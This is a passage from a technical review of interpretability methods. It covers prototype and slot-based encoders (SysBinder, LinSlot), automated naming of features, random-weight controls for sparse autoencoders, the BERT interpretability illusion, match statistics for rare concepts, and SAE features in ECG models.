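Even for faces, a prototype and a brain region can respond to the same photographs because of different features. A prototype that detects skin tones would help predict activity in a face region, just as one that detects long hair can be mistaken for a prototype of "woman".

Many of the top prototypes for another word region show food, which Chen and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that food pictures contain dense textures and repeated shapes that resemble strings of letters. If so, "food" describes the top images of those prototypes well, but not what the prototypes share with the region.

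A response in a visual region is also at most part of a concept. People can reason about faces, imagine them and recognise that a mask isn't a face, but predicting brain activity while someone looks at photographs tests little of this. Chen and colleagues say their prototypes don't necessarily correspond to prototypes in the brain.

### Editing images through the prototypes

To test what the weights control, Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to rebuild photographs from their prototype weights. They then changed the weights of the 20 prototypes that mattered most for face regions:

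- **Removal.** Setting the weights to zero removed faces from the example pictures and left most of the rest intact.
- **Addition.** Raising the weights made eye-like and mouth-like shapes appear on objects. In pictures that already had a face, it exaggerated features such as the mouth.
- **Moving.** Swapping the weights of a 3 × 3 block of patches containing a face with those of a nearby block moved the face.

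The same edits to 20 body prototypes removed hands and arms, or made fingers appear. Adding body prototypes also made the colour of some objects more skin-like, so at least some of these prototypes seem to represent colour as well as shape.

These results are better evidence than the top images because they show what changes when the weights change. But each edit affects 20 prototypes at once, so it tests them as a group, not each prototype separately. One of the 20 might respond to skin, another to round outlines and another to dark spots side by side, and removing all of them would still remove a face. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often the edits worked.

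The diffusion model also isn't part of the original network. It learned afterwards how weights correspond to pixels, so the edits show what information the weights contain, but not how the decoder trained with the prototypes uses that information.

Chen and colleagues also fed edited images back into their brain model. Raising the face prototypes increased the predicted response of face regions by a relative 0.81 on average, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. For body regions, the figures were 0.61 and 0.16. These are only predictions, since nobody showed the edited images to people in a scanner. They are also partly circular, because the chosen prototypes already had high weights for those regions in the brain model. If the generated image activates the same prototypes again, the predicted response will rise. A stricter test would have been to check whether face prototypes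 raise the prediction for face regions more than for body regions.

### SysBinder and its blocks

SysBinder, introduced in *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022), gives prototypes a narrower task. It represents each object in a scene with its own vector, called a slot, using the kind of attention in which learned vectors query the image. It then divides every slot into blocks, usually 8 or 16, and gives each block position its own memory of 64 prototypes, shared by all objects.

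Each block is the query, its prototypes are both the keys and the values, and a softmax-weighted mixture of the prototypes replaces the block. The network repeats the whole process three times, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the blocks. Training uses only images, so nothing assigns colour to one block and shape to another.

Singh and colleagues tested SysBinder on three versions of CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes containing simple objects. The easiest version varies only colour, shape and position. A harder one adds size and material and has 137 colours, and the third covers the objects and background with textures. Because the true attributes are known, the test can train a classifier to predict each one from a slot and measure how much the classifier relies on each block. This gives three scores:

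- **Disentanglement** is high if each block matters for only one attribute.
- **Completeness** is high if each attribute depends on only one block.
- **Informativeness** is the classifiers' accuracy.

The first two use entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. With three attributes, a block's disentanglement score is 1 if it matters only for colour, 0.37 if it matters equally for colour and shape, and 0 if it matters equally for all three. If the classifier for colour relies equally on two of eight blocks, completeness for colour is 0.67.

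On the two simpler versions, SysBinder scored nearly twice as high on disentanglement and completeness as earlier methods. When Singh and colleagues grouped similar block vectors from many images, one block's groups matched colour, another's matched shape and another's matched position. In the textured scenes, one block's groups put spheres together although their surfaces looked very different. Swapping the colour blocks of two objects made the decoder draw each object in the other's colour. Because the decoder was trained together with the blocks, this swap is more direct evidence that the model uses the blocks than the edits made with a separately trained diffusion model.

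### Why the block is a better unit than the prototype

SysBinder's prototypes help separate the attributes, but they aren't solely responsible. Without the prototype memories, classifiers could still read the attributes from the slots about as well, but disentanglement and completeness fell sharply. Replacing the decoder with a simpler type also lowered both scores a lot.

Individual prototypes don't line up with attribute values in the same way. Singh and colleagues found that a block usually spreads its attention over several prototypes, and that most prototypes are in use. The easiest scenes have only eight colours, while a colour block has 64 prototypes, so the prototypes in use can't match the colours one to one. When all blocks shared a single memory, attributes were spread over somewhat more blocks but remained largely separate. Every block in that version can use the same prototypes,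 so the meaning of a mixture of prototypes must depend on which block it is in.

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) allows a more direct comparison. It keeps SysBinder's blocks but sorts their vectors into clusters after training and treats each cluster as a concept. The paper then trains classifiers to name object attributes from different kinds of code. With 2,000 training examples, their accuracy was:

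| What the classifier receives | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| The full block vectors | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| The nearest prototype for each block, chosen after training | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Single prototypes, enforced gradually during training | 95.8% | 88.9% |
| Single prototypes, enforced from the start | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Clusters of block vectors | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The results in the fourth row are exactly what guessing would give. In CLEVR-Easy, for example, a guess has a one in eight chance of getting the colour right and a one in three chance of getting the shape right, which averages 22.9%. Forcing each block to use one prototype from the start apparently prevented the network from learning these attributes at all.

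The second row is more favourable to prototypes. An object's attributes can usually be predicted from its nearest prototype, although the results varied a lot between training runs. But a classifier can learn that five different prototypes all mean "red", so a high score doesn't require a single prototype for red. The clusters lose much less information and are easier to learn from. With 20 training examples on CLEVR-Easy, classifiers reached 94.2% with clusters and 64.9% with the full block vectors.

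The clusters don't perfectly match human concepts either. To explain the decisions of a network that used them, the paper lists 15 clusters with descriptions from human inspection. Twelve have a single description, such as "large" or "cube", but three are mixed: "red or gray", "small or blue" and "blue, green or purple". Grey also appears in four blocks. So the block is a better unit than the prototype, but colour isn't always confined to a single block of its own.

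The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues provide a mathematical reason to prefer groups over single directions. Each block adds zD to the output, where the rows of D are the block's directions and z holds their coordinates. For any rotation Q, (zQᵀ)(QD) = zD, so the directions can rotate within the block without changing its contribution. Rotation also preserves the length of z, which is all the method uses to decide whether the block is active. The data can therefore determine the space a block covers without determining any single direction in it. This argument doesn't transfer directly to SysBinder, because rotating a list of softmax weights would generally produce negative weights, but the experiments with SysBinder also support preferring groups.

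### Successors since 2025

Recent work has extended the block design more than it has examined the prototypes inside. *Dreamweaver* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to video. Its network predicts several future frames, which is meant to help its blocks capture how objects move as well as how they look. *DiCo* (2026) divides slots into parts for attributes such as colour, texture and shape, to find photographs of a person from a written description. Its slots are shared between images and text, so human language influences what they learn, unlike in SysBinder.

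The closest successor is *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026), which first trains the slots and then learns to divide them into blocks, each still a mixture of prototypes. The design assumes that a slot is roughly a sum of contributions from its attributes. To check this, the researchers subtracted the slots of two objects that differed in a single attribute, for example one red and one blue, and repeated this for another pair with the same difference. In the easiest scenes, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with a standard slot method, compared with 0.22 for changes in different attributes. In MOVi-C, a more complex set of scenes, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10, which the researchers attribute to errors in separating the objects.

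LinSlot had higher disentanglement and completeness than SysBinder on the two simpler versions of CLEVR, and its results varied less between seeds. Even the best SysBinder run had trouble swapping sizes in the harder version. In one set of tests, LinSlot scored 0.97 for disentanglement but 0.73 for completeness, so nearly every block specialised in one attribute, but some attributes were spread over several blocks.

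Gandhi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with the slots held fixed, the blocks are identifiable apart from their order and a shift. One assumption is that no attribute has as many values as there are combinations of two other attributes' values. This seems to exclude the ambiguity in the coloured shapes example, where one attribute with four values could equally be two attributes with two values each. The theory treats each value, such as "red", as a separate component of a block, but the network uses soft mixtures, so "red" can still be a blend of several prototypes. The tests score blocks rather than the prototypes in them. The comparisons with SysBinder use the same three synthetic datasets as before, and the model has no explicit representation of lighting or background, which both vary in real photographs.

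## Naming prototypes from examples, and checking the names against random controls

Unlike computer-generated scenes, photographs and web text don't come with a list of true attributes, so researchers usually name a prototype by looking at the inputs that use it most. The name is a guess, which they can test by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the prototype.

### From top examples to a score

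The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on a large collection of inputs and record every prototype's weight on each one.
2. For one prototype, take the ten or twenty inputs with the highest weight.
3. Ask a person or a language model to describe what these inputs have in common.
4. Give the description to a judge, usually another language model, and ask it to predict which new inputs activate the prototype. The quality of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

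The last step can show that a name is wrong. GPT-5.1 scored ProtoT's names on the same passages it had used to invent them, so the names weren't tested on new passages.

The judge's task varies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes detection, fuzzing and simulation. Retrieval is simpler and also works for images.

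| Method | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a passage contains any word that activates the prototype | Whether the description picks out the right passages |
| Fuzzing | Sees passages with some words marked, and decides whether the marks are on the activating words | Whether the description picks out the right words |
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly each word activates the prototype | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
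| Retrieval | Looks at the new inputs with the highest activation and decides which of them fit the name | Share of these inputs that fit |

For detection and fuzzing, researchers report either the share of correct answers or the AUROC, which is the probability that the judge rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures if half the examples are active.

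Simulation is more demanding because the judge has to predict how strong the activation is, as well as whether it occurs. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used it on a dictionary of 32,768 entries that they had trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 400 entries at random so that selection would not inflate the results. A language model described each entry from the passages that activated it most strongly, and a second model, fine-tuned for the task, predicted the activations in new passages from the description alone.

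The choice of inactive examples determines how hard the test is. Suppose a prototype responds only to zebras, but its description is "animals". In a test with 50 passages about zebras and 50 random ones, two of which mention some other animal, the judge gets 98 out of 100 right. The description would do badly on ordinary text. If one passage in 1,000 activates the prototype and 4% of the others mention an animal, the description produces about 40 false alarms for every correct prediction. Adding passages about horses and giraffes to the test would expose the mistake.

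### Why the sample has to cover the whole range

A name based on the top examples may fit only a small part of what a prototype does. Suppose a prototype has a weight of 0.9 on each of ten photographs of zebras and 0.05 on each of 10,000 photographs of grass. Its top ten images all show zebras, but they account for only 9 of its total weight of 509, or less than 2%.

Something like this may have happened in Huang and colleagues' dictionary. In one of their examples, Llama receives a hint that its user is male, followed by the user's question about hormonal imbalances. Two of the active entries they list as relevant to the user's gender have descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appears in the conversation. These entries plausibly respond strongly to the names and more weakly to men in general. A description based on the strongest examples would miss the weaker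 response, which is the relevant one here.

One solution is to draw test inputs from several weight bands, such as 0.02 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5 and above 0.5, and report a score for each. Another is to sample inputs with probability proportional to their weight, which tests whether the name fits most of what the prototype contributes. In the zebra example, about 98% of such a sample would show grass.

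In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) displayed images at the top of each entry's activation range and at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles, both for SAEs trained on CLIP and for SAEs with random weights. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer single theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### A softmax weight can rise because its rivals fell

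In a ReLU SAE, an entry's activation depends only on its own score. A softmax weight also depends on the scores of all the other prototypes. Take an encoder with three prototypes named "zebra", "horse" and "grass":

| Photograph | Scores for zebra, horse, grass | Weight of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| A zebra among horses | 4, 5, 3 | 0.24 |
| A barcode | 1, −3, −2 | 0.94 |

The photograph of the zebra has the higher "zebra" score, but the barcode gets almost four times the weight because the barcode matches the other two prototypes so poorly. Ranking examples by weight therefore puts the barcode first. If "active" means a weight above 0.5, the prototype is active for the barcode and inactive for the zebra, which is the opposite of what we would predict from the name "zebra".

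Ranking inputs by raw score doesn't solve this, because adding one vector to every key changes the raw scores but not the weights. For example, the added vector could raise all three of the barcode's scores by 6 without changing the zebra photograph's, which would put the barcode first again.

The ratio of two prototypes' attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, since log(a_i/a_j) = s_i − s_j. So a name for a softmax prototype is best understood as a contrast, such as "more like a zebra than like a horse or grass". A test can reflect this by giving the judge the names of the strongest competing prototypes and asking which prototype gets more weight. It should also include inputs where the concept is present but a competing prototype takes most of the weight. Otherwise a good name can score poorly just because of that competition.

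Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so testers also have to choose a threshold for "active" in advance, and they should report the temperature with it. Sparsemax removes the need for a threshold, but its weights, like softmax's, depend on the other prototypes.

### The interpretability illusion

Convincing top examples can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), annotators looked for patterns, meaning any shared properties, in the sentences that most activated individual neurons of BERT, an early language model. The sentences came from four collections of text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). Someone who used only one collection could easily have concluded that a neuron encoded a single simple concept,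 while someone who used another collection could have found a different one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had controls, whose results Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation on one of BERT's own coordinates | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
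| At random | 29 | 14% |

The samples are small, and Shi and colleagues note that the results have no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals would be roughly 61% to 91% for the coordinates, 66% to 91% for the random directions and 5% to 31% for the random sentences. BERT's coordinates therefore show no sign of being easier to interpret than random directions, but both clearly differ from random sentences. This makes random directions a harder control than the random sentences that ProtoT's developers used.

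One of the illusion's three causes is annotator error, because people sometimes see a pattern in sentences that have nothing in common. Another is the geometry of BERT's internal space, where sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Suppose that sentences about cooking lie near (3, 0), sentences about sport near (0, 3) and sentences about law near (−2, −2). Along the direction (1, 0), the top sentences are all about cooking. Along an arbitrary direction such as (−0.6, 0.8), the three groups score −1.8, 2.4 and −0.4, so the top sentences are all about sport. Almost any direction has a single group at its far end, so its top sentences will share an obvious theme.

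The remaining cause is that each collection covers only a small part of possible English. If a second collection has sentences about medicine near (2, −1) and sentences about travel near (−1, 1), the direction (1, 0), previously named "cooking", would be named "medicine". The direction measures the first coordinate, which neither name describes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided sentences into bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily from band to band, in different combinations of the four collections. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* reports that this revealed some directions in BERT with a consistent meaning. The analysis used the whole range of activation and several collections, so it avoided two of the weaknesses of top examples.

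### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked a similar question about SAEs and began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries.

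When all features were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, keeps the highest activations across a whole batch of inputs and found 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, ordinary top-k, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation. Top-k then found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Like the toy encoders for coloured shapes, these SAEs could reconstruct the data fairly well with the wrong dictionary.

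Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen-decoder SAE has random values that never change. Its keys train normally.
- The soft-frozen-decoder SAE starts with random values and can adjust them, but each value must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its keys also train normally.
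- The frozen-encoder SAE has random keys that never change. It learns only its values and the thresholds at which entries become active.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 entries and 500 million tokens of training text. These are the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active entries:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
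|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Reading a concept off one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The second test finds the entry whose activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on that entry. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test moves activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as its language. Its score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

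By that definition, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so in those settings the editing test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

To compute the automated interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random entries from each SAE. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, described each entry from up to 15 of its top sequences. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 sequences activated the entry. Fifty of them did, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random sequences that didn't. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen-decoder version. In the frozen-encoder SAE, about 30% of entries scored above 0.7. The frozen SAEs had entries for future events and deadlines, for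 measurements, and for words about kindness.

### Which part the names describe

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. However, their headline comparison for each test uses the baseline that did best, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for reading concepts. No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers tested, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for reading concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

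It also matters which part of the SAE was random. An entry's description covers the inputs that activate it, and the keys and thresholds determine which inputs those are. In the soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the keys trained freely. Its score of 0.88 shows that an entry can be easy to name even when its value remains close to a random vector, so the name may not describe what the entry adds to the output. The score doesn't show that random keys are as easy to name as trained ones. The frozen-encoder SAE tests that directly, and its names were much worse.

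A value that stays close to a random vector still has some room to learn. If its cosine similarity to its starting point is 0.8, it can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. That is a strong relationship in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the maximum similarity to such a feature to 0.31, lowered the concept-reading score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores apparently don't depend much on where the values point.

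The frozen encoder is the most informative of the three for prototypes, because most prototype names also come from the inputs that use them. Its results are still a problem for anyone who relies on a few well-chosen examples. If 30% of random keys have reasonably accurate descriptions, a dictionary of 73,728 random keys would contain more than 20,000 such entries, enough to select an impressive set of examples.

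### SAEs trained on random transformers

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. Heap and colleagues did the reverse. They trained ordinary top-k SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input)
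- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

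The noise control suggests an explanation. A random transformer still starts from the same embedding each time it receives the word "zebra", and an SAE can detect traces of that embedding in later layers. The resulting entry is active on one word, so it is very easy to describe and predict. If the embedding changes every time, the SAE has no consistent trace to detect.

Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. An entry active on a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, as expected if the later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. The SAEs had therefore found quite different features in the two kinds of model, a difference that the average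 interpretability score did not show.

The random network may also amplify structure in the words it receives. In small simulations, data made of a few active features kept that structure after passing through random layers, and sometimes showed it more strongly. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes in real transformers.

### What the random controls refute

These results show that a high average score doesn't prove that training produced meaningful features, but they don't show that the names are wrong. If a random key responds to words about kindness, and the description "kindness" predicts its activity on new text, then the key covers that concept on that text. Coverage, one of the four claims about a match, can therefore hold for an untrained vector. The control undermines the further claim that the encoder learned the concept, because drawing random keys from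 a network that already groups similar texts together could have produced the same result.

These results also don't show that SAEs learn nothing. Heap and colleagues state that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves. Some tests do separate trained models from random ones. Entropy did so here, and the share of features that reappear with a new seed fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are rare enough for a sparse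 dictionary to pick out.

Defenders of SAEs accept the results on random transformers but attribute them partly to the particular pipeline used to write and test descriptions. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* relays this view from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. The explanation is plausible, since a pipeline that gave less credit for single-word features would probably have distinguished trained models from random ones better. But accepting it also means conceding that a score means little until someone has shown that the pipeline gives random components lower scores.

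The commenter adds that it isn't surprising if SAEs learn the features of the data rather than those of the model. If a prototype encoder did the same, its prototypes could still match human concepts, because people form concepts from the same kind of data. It would cast more doubt on the claim that the rest of the network uses a prototype as a person uses the concept, which naming tests don't check.

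### A test that random directions fail

A naming test can be hard for a random direction to pass if the name is chosen before the direction is computed. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary for detecting dangerous concepts, such as "gasoline", inside models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, before the robot acts. For each concept, a language model wrote roughly 40 instructions that mention it, such as to pick up or move a knife. They ran these through the robot model, recorded its internal vectors and used the direction in which the vectors varied most as the concept's dictionary entry.

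They then took tasks they had not used to build the dictionary, calculated how strongly each one activated an entry, and retrieved the ten with the highest values. Two members of the team judged whether each of these tasks involved the concept. One control replaced the learned direction with a random one, and the other assigned the concept names to the wrong directions.

| Concept | Learned direction | Random direction | Shuffled names |
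|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Towel | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Knife | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Child | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Average of all seven concepts | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The results probably differ from those of the BERT experiment because the judges were asked a different question. The BERT annotators could report any pattern they noticed, so a random direction passed if its top sentences had anything in common. Here the judges had to look for a specific concept, such as a knife, so a random direction would not have passed just because its top ten tasks all took place at a kitchen counter. The shuffled names show that a concept appears in the retrieved tasks by chance roughly 31% of the time.

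The result is good evidence that this kind of network contains directions for "knife" and "gasoline" that work on new tasks. It is less informative about prototypes that nobody assigned a meaning to, because Wen and colleagues built each direction from sentences about its concept. The judges were also members of the team, and the paper doesn't mention whether they knew which direction had retrieved each task. A smaller problem is that figures such as 0.93 must be averages over several retrievals that the paper doesn't describe, since precision over ten tasks can only be a multiple of 0.1. Like any test of top examples, this one also doesn't examine weaker activations.

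When an encoder is trained without labels, its prototypes can be named after training and before the test. One person or model names a prototype from one set of inputs, and a judge who hasn't seen those inputs applies the fixed name to a new set.

### Controls for a prototype encoder

A prototype's top examples can look coherent for several reasons that have nothing to do with what the prototype learned. Four controls deal with the main ones:

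| Control | What it keeps and what it replaces | Explanation it excludes if the trained prototypes do clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random keys | Keeps the trained earlier layers, replaces the keys | Any direction in this network's space is just as easy to name |
| Untrained backbone | Keeps the training of the prototypes, randomises the layers before them | The theme is a simple property of the input that would survive any network |
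| Shuffled names | Keeps the prototypes, gives each one another prototype's name | The names are so vague, or the judge so generous, that any name would fit |
| Raw input similarity | Keeps one top example, finds its neighbours without the encoder | The examples look alike on the surface, and the prototype adds nothing |

In the random control, W_Q and the earlier layers have to stay fixed along with the keys. An input's score is x·(W_Qᵀk_i)/τ, so if W_Q continues to train, it can turn random keys into learned comparisons. If there are no more prototypes than query dimensions and the random keys are linearly independent, it could reproduce the trained encoder's scores exactly. The temperature should be adjusted until the weights are about as concentrated as in the trained encoder, because otherwise the difference in concentration alone will make the two sets of top examples differ.

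The method for drawing the random keys also matters. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE got a reconstruction score of 0.48 with frozen keys drawn evenly from all directions, but only 0.11 with frozen keys drawn to vary the way Gemma's activations do. A weak control makes the trained encoder look good, so it is safest to try both methods and compare the encoder against the stronger control.

Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the untrained backbone should keep the scale of the trained weights. On several measures, their rescaled random models were closer to the trained model than the model was before its first training step. For a text encoder, the untrained backbone needs two versions, one with the trained word embeddings and one with random embeddings. If the prototypes are easy to name only in the version with trained embeddings, the embeddings already supply the themes. Measuring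 how many different words activate each prototype also helps, because prototypes for single words could otherwise make the random network look as good as the trained one.

Shuffling the names takes almost no compute because it requires no training. If the correct names score 0.80 and shuffled names score 0.72, only 0.08 of the score depends on having the right name. A name like "educational or expository texts", which one ProtoT prototype received, would score about as well on most other prototypes trained on the same educational web pages. A stricter version swaps names only between prototypes that tend to be active on the same inputs. It tests, for example, whether the name "zebra" fits its own prototype better than "horse" does.

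To control for raw input similarity, one could take a prototype's top photograph and find those closest to it in colour and texture, or take its top passage and find those that share the most words with it. A person or model then names this group and tests the name in the usual way, using membership of the group in place of the prototype's activity. If the neighbours of a zebra photograph are other black-and-white pictures, while the prototype's examples include zebras in drawings and at dusk, the prototype responds to more than surface similarity. If both groups show zebras on the same patch of grass, the collection probably contains many near-copies and can't show what the prototype responds to.

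The random controls have to go through all the same steps as the trained prototypes, including filters like the CLIP clustering that Chen and colleagues used on their top images.

Average scores do not show which individual names to trust. One could score 200 random keys and accept a trained prototype's name only if its score beats the tenth-highest of theirs. About 5% of random keys would pass this test, so roughly 50 of 1,000 prototypes would pass even if training had achieved nothing. The evidence that training helped is therefore how far the number of accepted names exceeds 50.

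## Comparing prototypes with labelled concepts and human judgements

Instead of deriving a name from a prototype's examples, researchers can start with a concept that people have already labelled, such as "zebra" in a collection of photographs, and look for a prototype whose weight follows the labels. The labels give every input a fixed right answer, but the score for how well a prototype matches them still depends heavily on how common the concept is and on how many prototypes or labels the researchers tried.

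### Precision, recall and rare concepts

Once there is a threshold for "active", two numbers describe a match. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the prototype. Precision is the share of the prototype's activations where the concept is present. (F1 combines the two.)

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs contain a concept, and that a prototype is active on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest:

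| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Inactive | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Recall is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%, but only 90 of the 585 activations are correct, so precision is about 15% and F1 is 0.26. If half of the inputs contained the concept, the same prototype would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. A prototype's precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of how often its activations are correct on ordinary inputs.

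AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, because it measures how likely a random input with the concept is to get a higher weight than a random input without it. If we record only "active" or "inactive" and count ties as half, it is 0.925 in both collections. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing datasets, but a prototype can score above 0.9 even when most of its activations are false alarms. It is safest to also report precision at the concept's frequency in ordinary use.

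### The best match among many

Suppose a researcher compares one prototype with 1,000 unrelated labels, and each label has a 1% chance of passing the match threshold by luck. If the labels are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, and on average ten will pass. The researcher can therefore report a "match" for almost any prototype, including a random one. Searching thousands of prototypes for the best match to one label creates the same problem.

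Choosing the label on one dataset and testing only that label on another avoids this problem. Each of the ten labels that passed by luck has only a 1% chance of passing again, while a real match should usually pass both times. The two datasets shouldn't share near-copies of the same photograph or recordings of the same patient, because a lucky match on the first would then tend to recur on the second.

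### One prototype or the whole vector

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a label from a network's internal vector. If a probe on the compressed vector z can detect "red", then z contains information about red, but the network may not have a prototype for red.

The two toy encoders for coloured shapes show the difference. Both rebuild every input exactly, so their z is the same and no probe on z can tell them apart. For example, a probe that reads the first number of z detects "red" perfectly in both. In the first encoder, the best single prototypes for "red" are "red square" and "red circle", which do equally well. Each gets all the weight on one of the two red inputs and none on any other input, so its AUROC is 0.75. In the second encoder, the "red" prototype gets half the weight on each red input and none on the blue ones, so its AUROC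 is 1.

The algebra explains why. If the probe multiplies z by a list of numbers w, then

w·z = a_1(w·v_1) + … + a_N(w·v_N)

so a linear probe on z is really a weighted sum of all the prototype weights, and any blend of prototypes can make it succeed.

A linear probe on z can also miss a concept that one prototype captures. Take three prototypes, "cold", "mild" and "hot", with keys −5, 0 and 5 and values −1, 0 and 1. For the queries −1, 0 and 1, z is close to −1, 0 and 1. The "mild" prototype gets a weight of 0.33 on the mild input and less than 0.01 on the other two, so a threshold on this weight separates the mild input from the others. A linear probe on z can't do this, because it can only rank the inputs from cold to hot or from hot to cold, and both orders put "mild" in the middle. Training another linear probe on all the prototype weights avoids this problem, since it can use a single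 weight or any combination of them.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from "the network's internal vector contains it" to "it explains what the network computes". They place a successful probe near the low end.

### Heart signals as a test case

In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score for an SAE, which makes their study a useful template for studying prototype encoders. They trained the SAE on a network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints called leads. The SAE has 8,192 entries, and on average 128 are active for each tenth of a second of one lead. They took each entry's highest activation in the recording, because many abnormalities last only a moment and averaging would dilute them.

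They then compared the entries with 16 diagnoses in about 15,000 recordings from patients who weren't in the training set. These are AUROCs for the network's last layer, where "own vector" means the 768 numbers the network itself uses:

| Diagnosis | Best number in own vector | Best SAE entry | Probe on own vector | Probe on all SAE entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
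| Left bundle branch block | 0.891 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.946 |
| Inferior infarct | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.654 | 0.712 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.875 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.929 | 0.946 |

The average of 0.88 hides a difference between diagnoses. For left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, one entry does almost as well as all 8,192 together. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, the entries clearly contain the information, but no single entry represents the condition. One possible reason is that doctors look for it partly by adding up wave heights from different leads, while each activation belongs to a short stretch of one lead.

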